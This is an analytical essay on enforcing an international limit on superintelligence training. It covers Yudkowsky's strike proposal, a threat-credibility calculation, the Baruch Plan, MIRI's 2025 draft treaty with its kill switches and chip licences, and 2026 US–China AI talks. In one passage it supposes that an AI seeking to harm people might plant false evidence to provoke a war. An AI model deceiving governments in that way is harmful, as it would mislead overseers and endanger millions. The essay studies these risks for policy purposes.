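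The Cuban missile crisis has more in common with Yudkowsky's proposal than the other two do. American officials seriously considered bombing the missile sites, and the Soviet Union, a nuclear-armed state, gave up an important project it had already started. But in return, Washington promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. And because the sites were in Cuba, the Soviet Union could give them up and keep all the missiles it had at home.

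The best answer to the blackmail objection is that Xi's ultimatum lacks most of what Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. In the example, China acts alone and doesn't offer to stop its own AI development. A demand from a large coalition that had already shut down its own projects would look less like a rival's trick. Giving in would also be less likely to invite further demands, because the coalition would apply one rule to everybody.

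The critic anticipated part of this answer and argued that a nuclear power that refused to sign would put the coalition back in Xi's position. This seems right for a country that had always rejected the treaty, but less convincing for one that signed and then openly violated it. If the United States had agreed to a limit, and China's large data centres were still shut, American officials would find it harder to dismiss a Chinese demand as blackmail. The chance that they would comply is probably well above 1 per cent, though no historical case is similar enough to show how far above.

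Announcing the threat early should also help because, as Sechser and Fuhrmann point out, people take greater risks to keep what they have than to gain something new. A government could quietly drop a plan for a forbidden data centre much more easily than it could close one it had built and boasted about.

They also think nuclear coercion usually fails because a nuclear attack is a poor way to get most things states want, such as territory or a change of leader. A conventional strike on a data centre avoids this problem because its only purpose is to destroy the site.

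Another of their reasons, which is harder to avoid, is that the state making a demand usually cares less about the outcome than the state resisting it. Yudkowsky's coalition would be an exception, because its members would think their own lives were at stake. But the violator would have to believe that they thought so.

### Other objections

The same critic argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. It could spend billions or even trillions on making AI safe. It could also impose sanctions on a country that broke the ban, or cut off its internet access and chip supply.

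Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably try most of these measures before bombing anyone, so the disagreement is about what to do if those measures fail. Neither safety research nor a chip cut-off would be likely to stop a training run that was ready to start. But the critic also argued that the danger depends on how people respond to it. If governments put enormous effort into safety, the chance of disaster should fall, and the case for risking a nuclear war would weaken. This is a good argument unless Yudkowsky is right that the safety problem needs decades of work, in which case extra money would not make an imminent forbidden run much safer.

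The moral objection concerns countries that never agreed to the limits. The critic imagined Uganda building an AI to cure a disease among its people. Foreign governments order Uganda to stop, though it has signed no treaty with them, and bomb it when it refuses. The critic thought this would be wrong even with compensation.

One answer is that Uganda's AI would endanger people in every other country, who never agreed to that either. Most people accept that a government may use force against a serious threat to its citizens' lives, even if whoever is causing it means well. But this depends on the threat being real and fairly close, and the threat from an AI for medical research might be neither. Yudkowsky considered an exception for AI trained only on biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated the ban at all. He also distinguishes lawful force from violence, a distinction that is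 more persuasive when the target has accepted the law. A state that signed the treaty and broke it would have a much weaker complaint than Uganda.

The critic's last worry was that false intelligence might lead a government to go to war over a data centre that did not exist, as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq did not have. An AI that wanted to harm people might even provoke such a war by planting evidence to convince other countries that Russia was hiding a forbidden data centre.

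This danger is small when the violation is open. In other cases the accused country could invite inspectors. But Iraq let inspectors back in four months before the invasion, and it went ahead even though they found no such weapons. A coalition would need to decide in advance what evidence it required before a strike and how the accused could clear itself.

### A calculation with invented numbers

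The objections are easier to compare as numbers. Let *a* be the chance that the violator's project causes an AI catastrophe if nobody interferes, and *s* the share of that risk that a strike would remove. Let *n* be the chance that the strike causes a nuclear war, and *L* the loss from that war relative to the loss from an AI catastrophe. Let *c* be the chance that the violator complies when threatened.

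If the violator complies, the whole risk *a* disappears. If it refuses, the coalition strikes, which removes only the share *s* and adds an expected loss of *nL*. The threat is worth making if

*a*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*] > (1 − *c*)*nL*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.1, *s* is 0.5, *n* is 0.2 and *L* is 0.5. Nobody knows the real values. If the chance of compliance, *c*, is 1 per cent, as in the example of Xi's ultimatum, the left side is 0.051 and the right side is 0.099, so the threat does more harm than good. If the chance is 60 per cent, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.04, so the threat is worth making. With these values, the two sides are equal when *c* is one-third.

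But a threat can pass this test even though the coalition would regret carrying it out. Once the violator has refused, *c* no longer matters, and a strike is worthwhile only if *as* is greater than *nL*. When *a* is 0.1, the strike would remove 0.05 of AI risk and add 0.1 of expected loss from nuclear war, so the coalition would do better to back down. A violator that could work this out would refuse, so the coalition could hardly count on a 60 per cent chance of compliance.

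The table repeats both tests for other values of *a* and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Chance of AI catastrophe (*a*) | Net gain from striking after a refusal | Chance of compliance needed to justify the threat |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | −0.095 | 90% |
| 5% | −0.075 | 60% |
| 10% | −0.050 | 33% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | +0.150 | 0% |
| 95% | +0.375 | 0% |

Above 20 per cent, the strike is worth making even if the violator was never going to comply. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a repost of the TIME article, saw the dispute in a similar way. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 per cent, and nearly everyone would support them if it were 50 per cent or more.

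The 20 per cent threshold depends heavily on *L*. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would be only a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe, because many people would survive it, would strike at any risk above 4 per cent. Someone who thinks the two would be equally bad would strike only if the risk were above 40 per cent.

The model also leaves out a good deal, much of which counts against the threat. It assumes a single strike, but a determined violator would rebuild. If the coalition had to strike three times to remove the same half of the risk, and each strike carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, the overall chance of nuclear war would be 49 per cent. With *a* at 0.1, the threat would then need about a 66 per cent chance of compliance. The threat itself might make the violator hurry or move its chips underground, which would raise *a* and lower *s*. The model omits deaths in a conventional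 war and the benefits people would lose if the forbidden AI would have been safe. It also assumes the intelligence is correct. If there were only an even chance that the project existed, the benefits of the threat would halve, and the chance of compliance needed would rise from 33 to 60 per cent. An innocent country might be unable to comply because it would have nothing to shut down.

Other factors the model omits would strengthen the case for the threat. A strike on one violator might discourage the next, and an early, public threat might prevent the violation altogether. The model also compares the threat only with doing nothing, though the coalition could instead use measures such as sanctions or covert sabotage. Those might remove less of the risk from AI but carry a much smaller chance of nuclear war.

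### When the two sides disagree about the danger

The calculation so far has used a single value of *a*, but in a real dispute governments would disagree about how dangerous the project was. A government that thought its own project had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone would be unlikely to start it, so an open violation would most likely come from a government that put the risk much lower, perhaps near the 5 per cent in the book's supplement.

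Suppose the coalition puts the risk at 50 per cent and the violator puts it at 5 per cent, and they agree on everything else. The violator uses its own estimate to predict what the coalition will do. On that estimate, a strike would remove 0.025 of AI risk and add 0.1 of expected loss from nuclear war, so the violator concludes that no sensible government would order one. It assumes the coalition is bluffing and continues. The coalition sees a net gain of 0.15 from striking, so it strikes, creating a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war even though each side has acted reasonably by its own estimate.

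The violator wrongly assumed that the coalition saw the same danger as it did. The threat's credibility depends on what the violator believes the coalition's estimate of the risk to be, whether or not that estimate is correct. This is why Yudkowsky wanted the allies to be explicit even if they were wrong about AI.

A coalition might also exaggerate the risk, talking as if it were 50 per cent when it believed it was 10, in the hope of frightening the violator into stopping. If the violator carried on anyway, the coalition would have to back down, or strike against its own judgement to protect its reputation. After a few such bluffs, nobody would believe a coalition's genuine threats.

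More evidence about AI may not bring the estimates together in time. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of catastrophe. The Argument's review of their book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, accepts that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it had its own goals and no wish to protect people. But the reviewer was still unsure whether developers could make an AI want the right things, and doubted that the world would give up AI's promised wealth without proof that the danger was real and near. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thinks the book's argument depends on unsettled questions. Two governments could read the same research and, in good faith, put the risk of catastrophe at 5 and 50 per cent.

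Explicit warnings would help, but governments do not always believe them. Yudkowsky blames both world wars on a lack of clarity about what would make countries fight. But in March 1939 Britain and France publicly promised to defend Poland. Hitler invaded in September anyway, partly because he doubted they would fight after they had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, explain why such crises are hard to predict. States that care little, or are clearly weaker, usually give way early. The remaining states tend to be well matched in strength and commitment, and the result depends on what each side reveals about itself during the crisis. A government that started a forbidden run after years of public warnings would already have decided that it could tolerate the threat, so the coalition would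 need to reveal something new to change its mind.

Saying that AI might kill everyone would probably not convince a rival, since a country that merely wanted to hold the rival back would say the same. Shutting down its own large data centres and letting foreign inspectors check them would be more convincing, because a government that thought the risk was small would not want to make that sacrifice. The United States could send the strongest signal because it has the most to give up. If the United States were the violator and China had shut down its data centres, US officials might conclude that China had only stopped a race it was losing.

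## The Baruch Plan and the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

A threat against a violator is easier to believe if governments have agreed in writing what counts as a violation and who may respond to it. The UN Charter is a poor model for such an agreement because each permanent member of the Security Council can veto its own punishment. In 1946 the United States tried to remove that veto for atomic weapons through the Baruch Plan. By contrast, the November 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the United States and China a veto over nearly all collective decisions, but lets any member act against a violator without the others' approval.

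### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal turned to consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to prepare an American proposal. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the Commission, altered their report and presented his own version on 14 June. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), his provision for automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

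Baruch's speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), calls for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity worldwide. It would control uranium and thorium supplies, run the plants that made material for bombs, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could still operate research reactors and other less dangerous equipment under licence. The authority's exclusive control of dangerous activities would make inspection simpler, because anyone else seen running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for.

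Baruch wanted to spread the plants around the world, and he worried that a government might seize one. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance and make them as immediate and certain as possible. They would apply to possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence. He also suggested that the UN could punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. He insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

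Baruch left the penalties for the nations to choose, and he gave the Authority no army. Punishing a great power that had seized a plant would probably have meant a war that other great powers would have had to fight. Abolishing the veto would have removed a legal obstacle to that war, but those powers would still have had the same reasons to avoid it.

Some strategists noticed the gap at the time. One early study, now in the archive of the human rights group ICAAD, predicted that UN forces could ultimately defeat any aggressor except a permanent member, which it called "a large exception". It also considers a separate treaty in which every country with the bomb would promise to retaliate automatically against anyone who used one illegally. Such a treaty would bypass the veto, because the Charter allows collective self-defence. But it would punish only an atomic attack, and Baruch wanted to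 punish countries for preparing for one.

### The Soviet answer

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order five days later in a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). According to an American chronology, also in the ICAAD archive, countries would have had to destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of ratification, and Moscow insisted on keeping the veto.

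Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and stopped Soviet bomb research while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. A parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that the American proposal "postponed everything essential" by making the elimination of the bomb depend on a series of conditions that would be slow to meet.

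The Soviet Union did soften its position on inspection. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal the next month for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council. By December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he rejected majority votes on punishment, which he said would contradict the UN Charter.

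On 30 December, ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *1946* (Kihss, 1946), a newspaper report from that day, described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement left. But the plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The United States also could not abolish the Soviet veto without Soviet consent, because every permanent member must ratify an amendment to the Charter.

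### Could any version have passed?

Baruch's insistence on punishment gave Gromyko his best objection. A plan closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal report would have removed that objection and might have prolonged the talks, but it might still not have produced a deal.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, the American administration had given up whatever hope it once had. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, adds that Washington saw its bombs as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe while American forces were going home.

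Stalin had also started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his own weapons. Gromyko said this some forty years after the events, but the Wilson Center's documents fit his account. They show Stalin and Molotov, his foreign minister, carefully editing the Soviet proposals while the bomb programme continued. The Soviet Union tested its first device in August 1949. The veto clause probably gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse a plan it would have refused anyway.

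Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from one episode, and they list several differences between atomic energy in 1946 and AI now. One of them makes a limit on AI especially hard to agree on. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from building more, so it can agree to a ceiling, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

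### What the MIRI draft forbids

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22, anyone can train freely. The ceiling is lower, at 10^23, for further training of a model that existed when the agreement began.

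These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead and leave a margin for better algorithms. As with the dangerous plants in Baruch's plan, nobody would have to prove a violator's intentions, because under Article II the members would assume that any unauthorised development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence.

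Within 120 days after the agreement starts, each country would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and put it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Somebody who stayed just under the limit could therefore do a small run in secret, but a forbidden one would take too long to be practical.

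By contrast, Colossus 2, a large data centre in Tennessee with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 minutes. The three-month run imagined earlier for China and the United States would use about 9,000 times the permitted amount.

The draft leaves these chips where they are, often in private hands, so that people can keep using existing AI. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden run the same day, whereas Baruch expected a country that seized an atomic plant to need up to a year to build a bomb. Scher and colleagues discuss this problem and say a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them. They decided against this because they were optimistic that good verification, backed by the political will to enforce the agreement, would stop rogue states. That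 optimism seems much less justified when the rogue state is one of the two countries running the agreement.

### A council of two

An Executive Council governs the agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. The Council can act only if both countries agree, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work.

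*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was much closer to Baruch's idea. Its council had 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries. Most decisions, including whether to inspect a suspicious site, needed only a majority, so the other members could outvote China or the United States. It is easier to imagine Washington and Beijing signing the November version, because neither would have to submit to a vote it might lose, but for the same reason its Council can do very little to either of them.

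The veto does not always protect a violator, however. It blocks whatever requires a joint decision, so its effect depends on what happens when there isn't one:

| Decision in the November draft | Who must agree | If the US or China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspicious site at short notice | Both | No inspection |
| Finding a violation, ordering a country to give up chips, or calling for sanctions | Both | No finding and no penalty |
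| Allowing a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both | No permitted run |
| Allowing a sale of chip-making equipment | Both | No permitted sale |
| Taking a Protective Action | Any one member | The action can go ahead |

The rule on chip-making equipment would be new in international politics. If the United States broke the limit, China could refuse to approve further sales of lithography machines to American factories, and the treaty would require the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling them. The United States could do the same to China. Like any other cut-off, though, this would come too late to stop a training run on existing chips.

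### From complaint to Protective Action

Article XI sets out what happens when one member suspects another of a violation. The complainant notifies the accused, the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to judge it or to order a challenge inspection. The accused must open the site for a challenge inspection within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the accused surrender AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

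Article XII covers Protective Actions, which are measures to stop the development of superintelligence. They include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures, and the use of military force to destroy AI hardware. A member can act alone against another member or a non-member if it has "credible evidence" of a forbidden project and its response is necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

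Article XII also has rules meant to keep an attack limited. The attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It cannot use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. In return, the other members agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The Council then reviews whether the attack was justified.

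Under Article XV, a country can withdraw after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. A country that complied would leave without the means to train a forbidden model. But a government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have no reason to give up its chips first, so it would probably break the agreement instead.

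### If China broke the agreement

Suppose that on 1 March China expels the inspectors and announces that it will train beyond the limit. The United States files a complaint. China acknowledges the complaint and, by 6 March, repeats its announcement. The United States then asks the Council for an inspection, and China refuses consent.

Losing the inspection hardly matters, since nobody disputes what China is doing. The Council's inability to declare a violation or call for sanctions matters more, because governments that wanted to keep trading with China could point out that no official body had found it guilty. The draft also has no procedure for expelling a violator or suspending its vote. Article I obliges members to assist, or at least not obstruct, measures against forbidden projects in countries outside the agreement, but it does not mention projects in member countries, so a violator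 may be slightly better off staying in.

The United States could still act alone. It would know where to strike, because China would have had to provide a register of its clusters, listing each one's location and number of chips, and update it every 90 days. The United States could first impose sanctions and ask the Security Council for help, but China would veto it. The United States could then use cyberattacks or bombing, or it could use the emergency exception to skip the earlier steps.

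At that point China would be bound by its promise not to retaliate, but it would have just broken the agreement's main promise. It could also argue that the attack was disproportionate, so its promise not to retaliate did not apply. The Council could not settle this, since it would presumably need American agreement to rule against the United States. The earlier wording in Article XII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* handled this better. A majority of the 15-member council could have condemned the attack, and the council had to report its review to a conference of all the members.

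The promise might do more to restrain countries that were not under attack. If Pakistan or Brazil had signed the agreement, it would have promised not to sanction the United States for a limited strike on China. The strike would then do the United States less diplomatic harm, but it would be just as dangerous.

### If the United States broke it

The formal procedure would fail in the same way if the United States were the violator, and China would have weaker options. It could use cyberattacks or sabotage against American projects, and Article XII would permit it to bomb Colossus 2. But China has far fewer ways than the United States to strike a distant country with conventional weapons. It could restrict rare earths again, but wider sanctions would require help from American allies, and the agreement would not oblige them to give it.

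China might then restart its own training. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that members with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that anyone can stop the violator. Iklé would have called this response restorative, and it would be much easier for China than bombing Tennessee. The agreement would then have failed completely within weeks of the American announcement.

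Scher and colleagues were mainly trying to solve a different problem, and they name countries outside the agreement and secret state projects inside it as the two main threats. The Council would work against a smaller country because its founders, the United States and China, would vote together. The draft also provides permission to attack either founder, information about where to attack, and some protection from criticism, but it does not make the attack any less likely to start a nuclear war.

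The precedents have the same limitation. For Article XII, Scher and colleagues cite the inspections and bombing that Iraq faced in the 1990s, and the sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against Iran. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and Iraq had just lost a war and accepted inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire. For Article XV, they cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and acknowledge that these did not stop its weapons programme. They caution that precedents show a measure is possible, not that it works.

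### Is a training run an armed attack?

Article XII claims a legal basis in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects the right of self-defence. According to Kihss, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1946 report similarly suggested that a sufficiently grave violation might give other countries a right to defend themselves, whatever the Security Council did.

Article 51, which *Individual and Collective Self-Defense in Article 51 of the Charter* quotes in full, preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some international lawyers take this literally and think a country must wait until an attack has begun. Others allow it to act slightly earlier, under a rule that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out in 1841. He wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", and leave no time for deliberation.

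Even Webster's rule applies only to an imminent attack. A government training a forbidden model might intend no harm, and the danger would come from losing control of the finished system months later. In 2004 a panel of senior figures advising the UN secretary-general considered a similar case, a hostile country acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons. The panel accepted that a state could strike first against an imminent attack. If the threat was real but not imminent, the panel thought the state should take its evidence to the Security Council, because allowing one country to act alone would mean allowing every country to. The International Court of Justice was stricter still in a 2005 judgment against Uganda, holding that Article 51 does not let states use force beyond its limits to protect their "perceived security interests".

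A minority legal argument would help Article XII. The Security Council called Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor a "clear violation" of the Charter, but *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* questions whether the violation was so clear. The Charter forbids force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", and a single raid on a reactor takes no land and replaces no government. Article XII forbids attackers to do either, so a strike that obeyed it would fit this argument well. But most international lawyers reject the argument because it would make almost any limited raid legal.

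Consent is a better legal basis for such strikes than self-defence, since a country that had signed the treaty would have accepted them in advance. The 1960 treaty that guaranteed the independence of Cyprus is a precedent. If Britain, Greece and Turkey could not agree on a joint response to a breach, each could take action alone to restore the original arrangement. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a Greek-backed coup, and its troops are still there. Lawyers still disagree about whether "action" ever included military force, and about whether a country can withdraw this kind of consent at the last moment. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

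Article XII avoids two of these problems because it is more explicit than the Cyprus treaty about force and bans permanent occupation. But a country that never signed has consented to nothing, so force against it would have to be justified by self-defence alone, and under present law it probably could not be. Many lawyers might be persuaded to stretch Webster's rule to cover a training run that everyone accepted would kill billions of people within days, but governments that agreed to that extent about the danger would be unlikely to need a legal justification.

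### Kill switches

The paper proposing the draft also mentions some devices that could stop a violator before anyone had to decide on an air strike. The draft leaves out the strongest versions to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

Article VII allows for chips with a remote off switch, but only the Executive Council can use it, so an accused member could refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could instead install mutual kill switches, which would let each permanently disable the other's clusters without needing its agreement at the time.

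A violator's obvious response would be to block the signal by disconnecting its data centres from outside networks before announcing anything. Inspectors would probably notice, which would give some warning, but the chips would keep working.

Kill switches could also make other crises worse. In a confrontation over Taiwan, each government would worry that the other might switch off computers that its banks, hospitals and perhaps its armed forces depended on. Both would have a reason to disconnect early, and each might mistake the other's disconnection for the start of a forbidden run. A hacker who got hold of the codes could do the same damage as a hostile government.

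### Licences that expire

A shared licence would prevent a government from evading controls by disconnecting its chips. Each new chip would contain a lock that needed regular approval from several governments, so a disconnected chip would stop working when its last approval ran out. If licences lasted 30 days, a violator could complete at most a third of a three-month training run after the other side stopped renewing them. With weekly licences, it could complete about 8 per cent.

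But a government that has seized the chips can take them to a laboratory and try to break the locks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure locks would take two to five years to develop. That estimate is for locks that could resist a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught tampering. A state in open violation has already accepted the consequences and could tamper freely, so the locks would have to meet a higher standard than the estimate assumes. The millions of chips already in use would also lack these locks unless engineers could add them later.

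The violator would also need to unlock only some of its chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that American companies owned very roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them had locks, the United States would need to break fewer than 8 per cent to assemble the equivalent of Colossus 2. China, with perhaps 2.7 million at the end of 2026, would need to break about 44 per cent. The locks would therefore restrain China considerably more than the United States, and Beijing would probably point this out.

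How long the locks delayed the chips' use would depend on how they failed. If the chips were all H100s and each took a technician an hour to unlock, 1,000 technicians working 40-hour weeks would need 30 weeks to unlock 1.2 million of them. If someone found a flaw that software could exploit, the locks might all fail in an afternoon.

Soviet nuclear weapons offer a partial comparison. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, but Moscow kept the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for security assurances and other compensation, before anyone found out how long it would have taken to get round the codes. The codes only had to hold long enough for the governments to negotiate. A shared chip licence might also give governments time to negotiate, provided the violator was willing to.

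### Data centres in other countries

The most direct way to prevent seizure is to keep the chips out of the violator's territory. Scher and colleagues suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement.

This would change who had to use force first. If American chips were in Switzerland, a president who wanted them for a forbidden run could not get them by sending the inspectors home. American troops would have to invade, which would clearly be an armed attack, and Switzerland could invoke Article 51. The Swiss would not need to win, because guards could wreck the chips before the troops reached them. Nuclear weapons would also be of little help, because although they can deter an attack on a data centre, they cannot be used to capture one intact.

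A great power would be more likely to pressure the host country, as the United States could pressure the countries that make its chips. Most countries with enough electricity and security for a giant data centre are allied to the United States or trade heavily with China. Spreading the chips over several hosts would help, because the violator would then have to win over or frighten all of them. Baruch wanted atomic plants spread around the world partly for a similar reason, although some of them would have been inside the great powers.

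Of the devices MIRI lists, this one would probably survive an attempted seizure best, but it would also be the hardest for the two governments to accept. Neither would want to move the computers its armed forces and intelligence agencies use, and MIRI already expects both to resist even ordinary inspection at such sites. The United States would have to send most of the world's AI chips abroad, and American companies would have to run their businesses from buildings that a foreign government could legally destroy. Chip factories would have to move as well, since a country that could still make its own chips could eventually replace the ones it had sent abroad.

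## Whether a US–China bargain could hold without an enforcer

The United States and China are nowhere near moving their chips abroad. So far they have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other if something goes badly wrong.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

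Both texts promised another exchange by the end of November. China's commerce ministry counted an AI discussion during the September trade talks as the first exchange, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due on 17 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen two days later, but neither government seems to have announced a separate dialogue session.

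After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had said something similar in November 2024, but only about the use of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained by late November how the new understanding would work.

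None of this limits what either country can train. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The governments have announced no inspections or penalties, and either could stop answering the other's calls without breaking a treaty. The incident channel could still help in a crisis. If an American AI system attacked Chinese computers by accident, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident before Beijing decided it was the start of a war.

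### What each side wants

Trump was not seeking limits on AI when he went into the September summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and saying that China did too. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that after the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent wants American companies to stay ahead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

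China is publicly more open to rules. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But China has much less computing power than the United States, so rules that slowed the leading country would benefit it whether or not it was worried about safety. Wang did not propose any particular limit, and nobody has asked China to give anything up, so it is hard to tell how much it would concede.

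Both governments would like to avoid a catastrophe. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that they also value AI as a way to compete, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. AI companies have the same problem. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

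On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. However, The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no common risk limits and that neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

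### How the US–Russian treaties worked

If the United States and China agreed to a real limit, the agreement would probably have to be self-enforcing, because no higher authority would punish a breach. Each country would comply because it would be worse off if it broke the agreement. The treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons worked this way for decades.

The last of them, New START, came into force in February 2011. It allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each country's restraint depended on the other's, because either could have responded to a large violation by taking warheads out of storage and putting them on its own missiles.

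A US–China bargain can hold without an enforcer only if each side can see what the other is doing. Under New START, the United States and Russia gave every missile and bomber an identification number and told each other when they moved one to a new base. They exchanged full lists of these weapons twice a year. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and its inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Both also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites.

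Either country could leave with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its "supreme interests" at risk. This right makes governments more willing to sign, gives an unhappy government a legal alternative to cheating, and gives the other side some warning. Three months' notice was enough for nuclear weapons because nobody could build a decisive number of missiles in that time. It would be much too short for an AI limit, because the forbidden training run imagined earlier would itself take three months.

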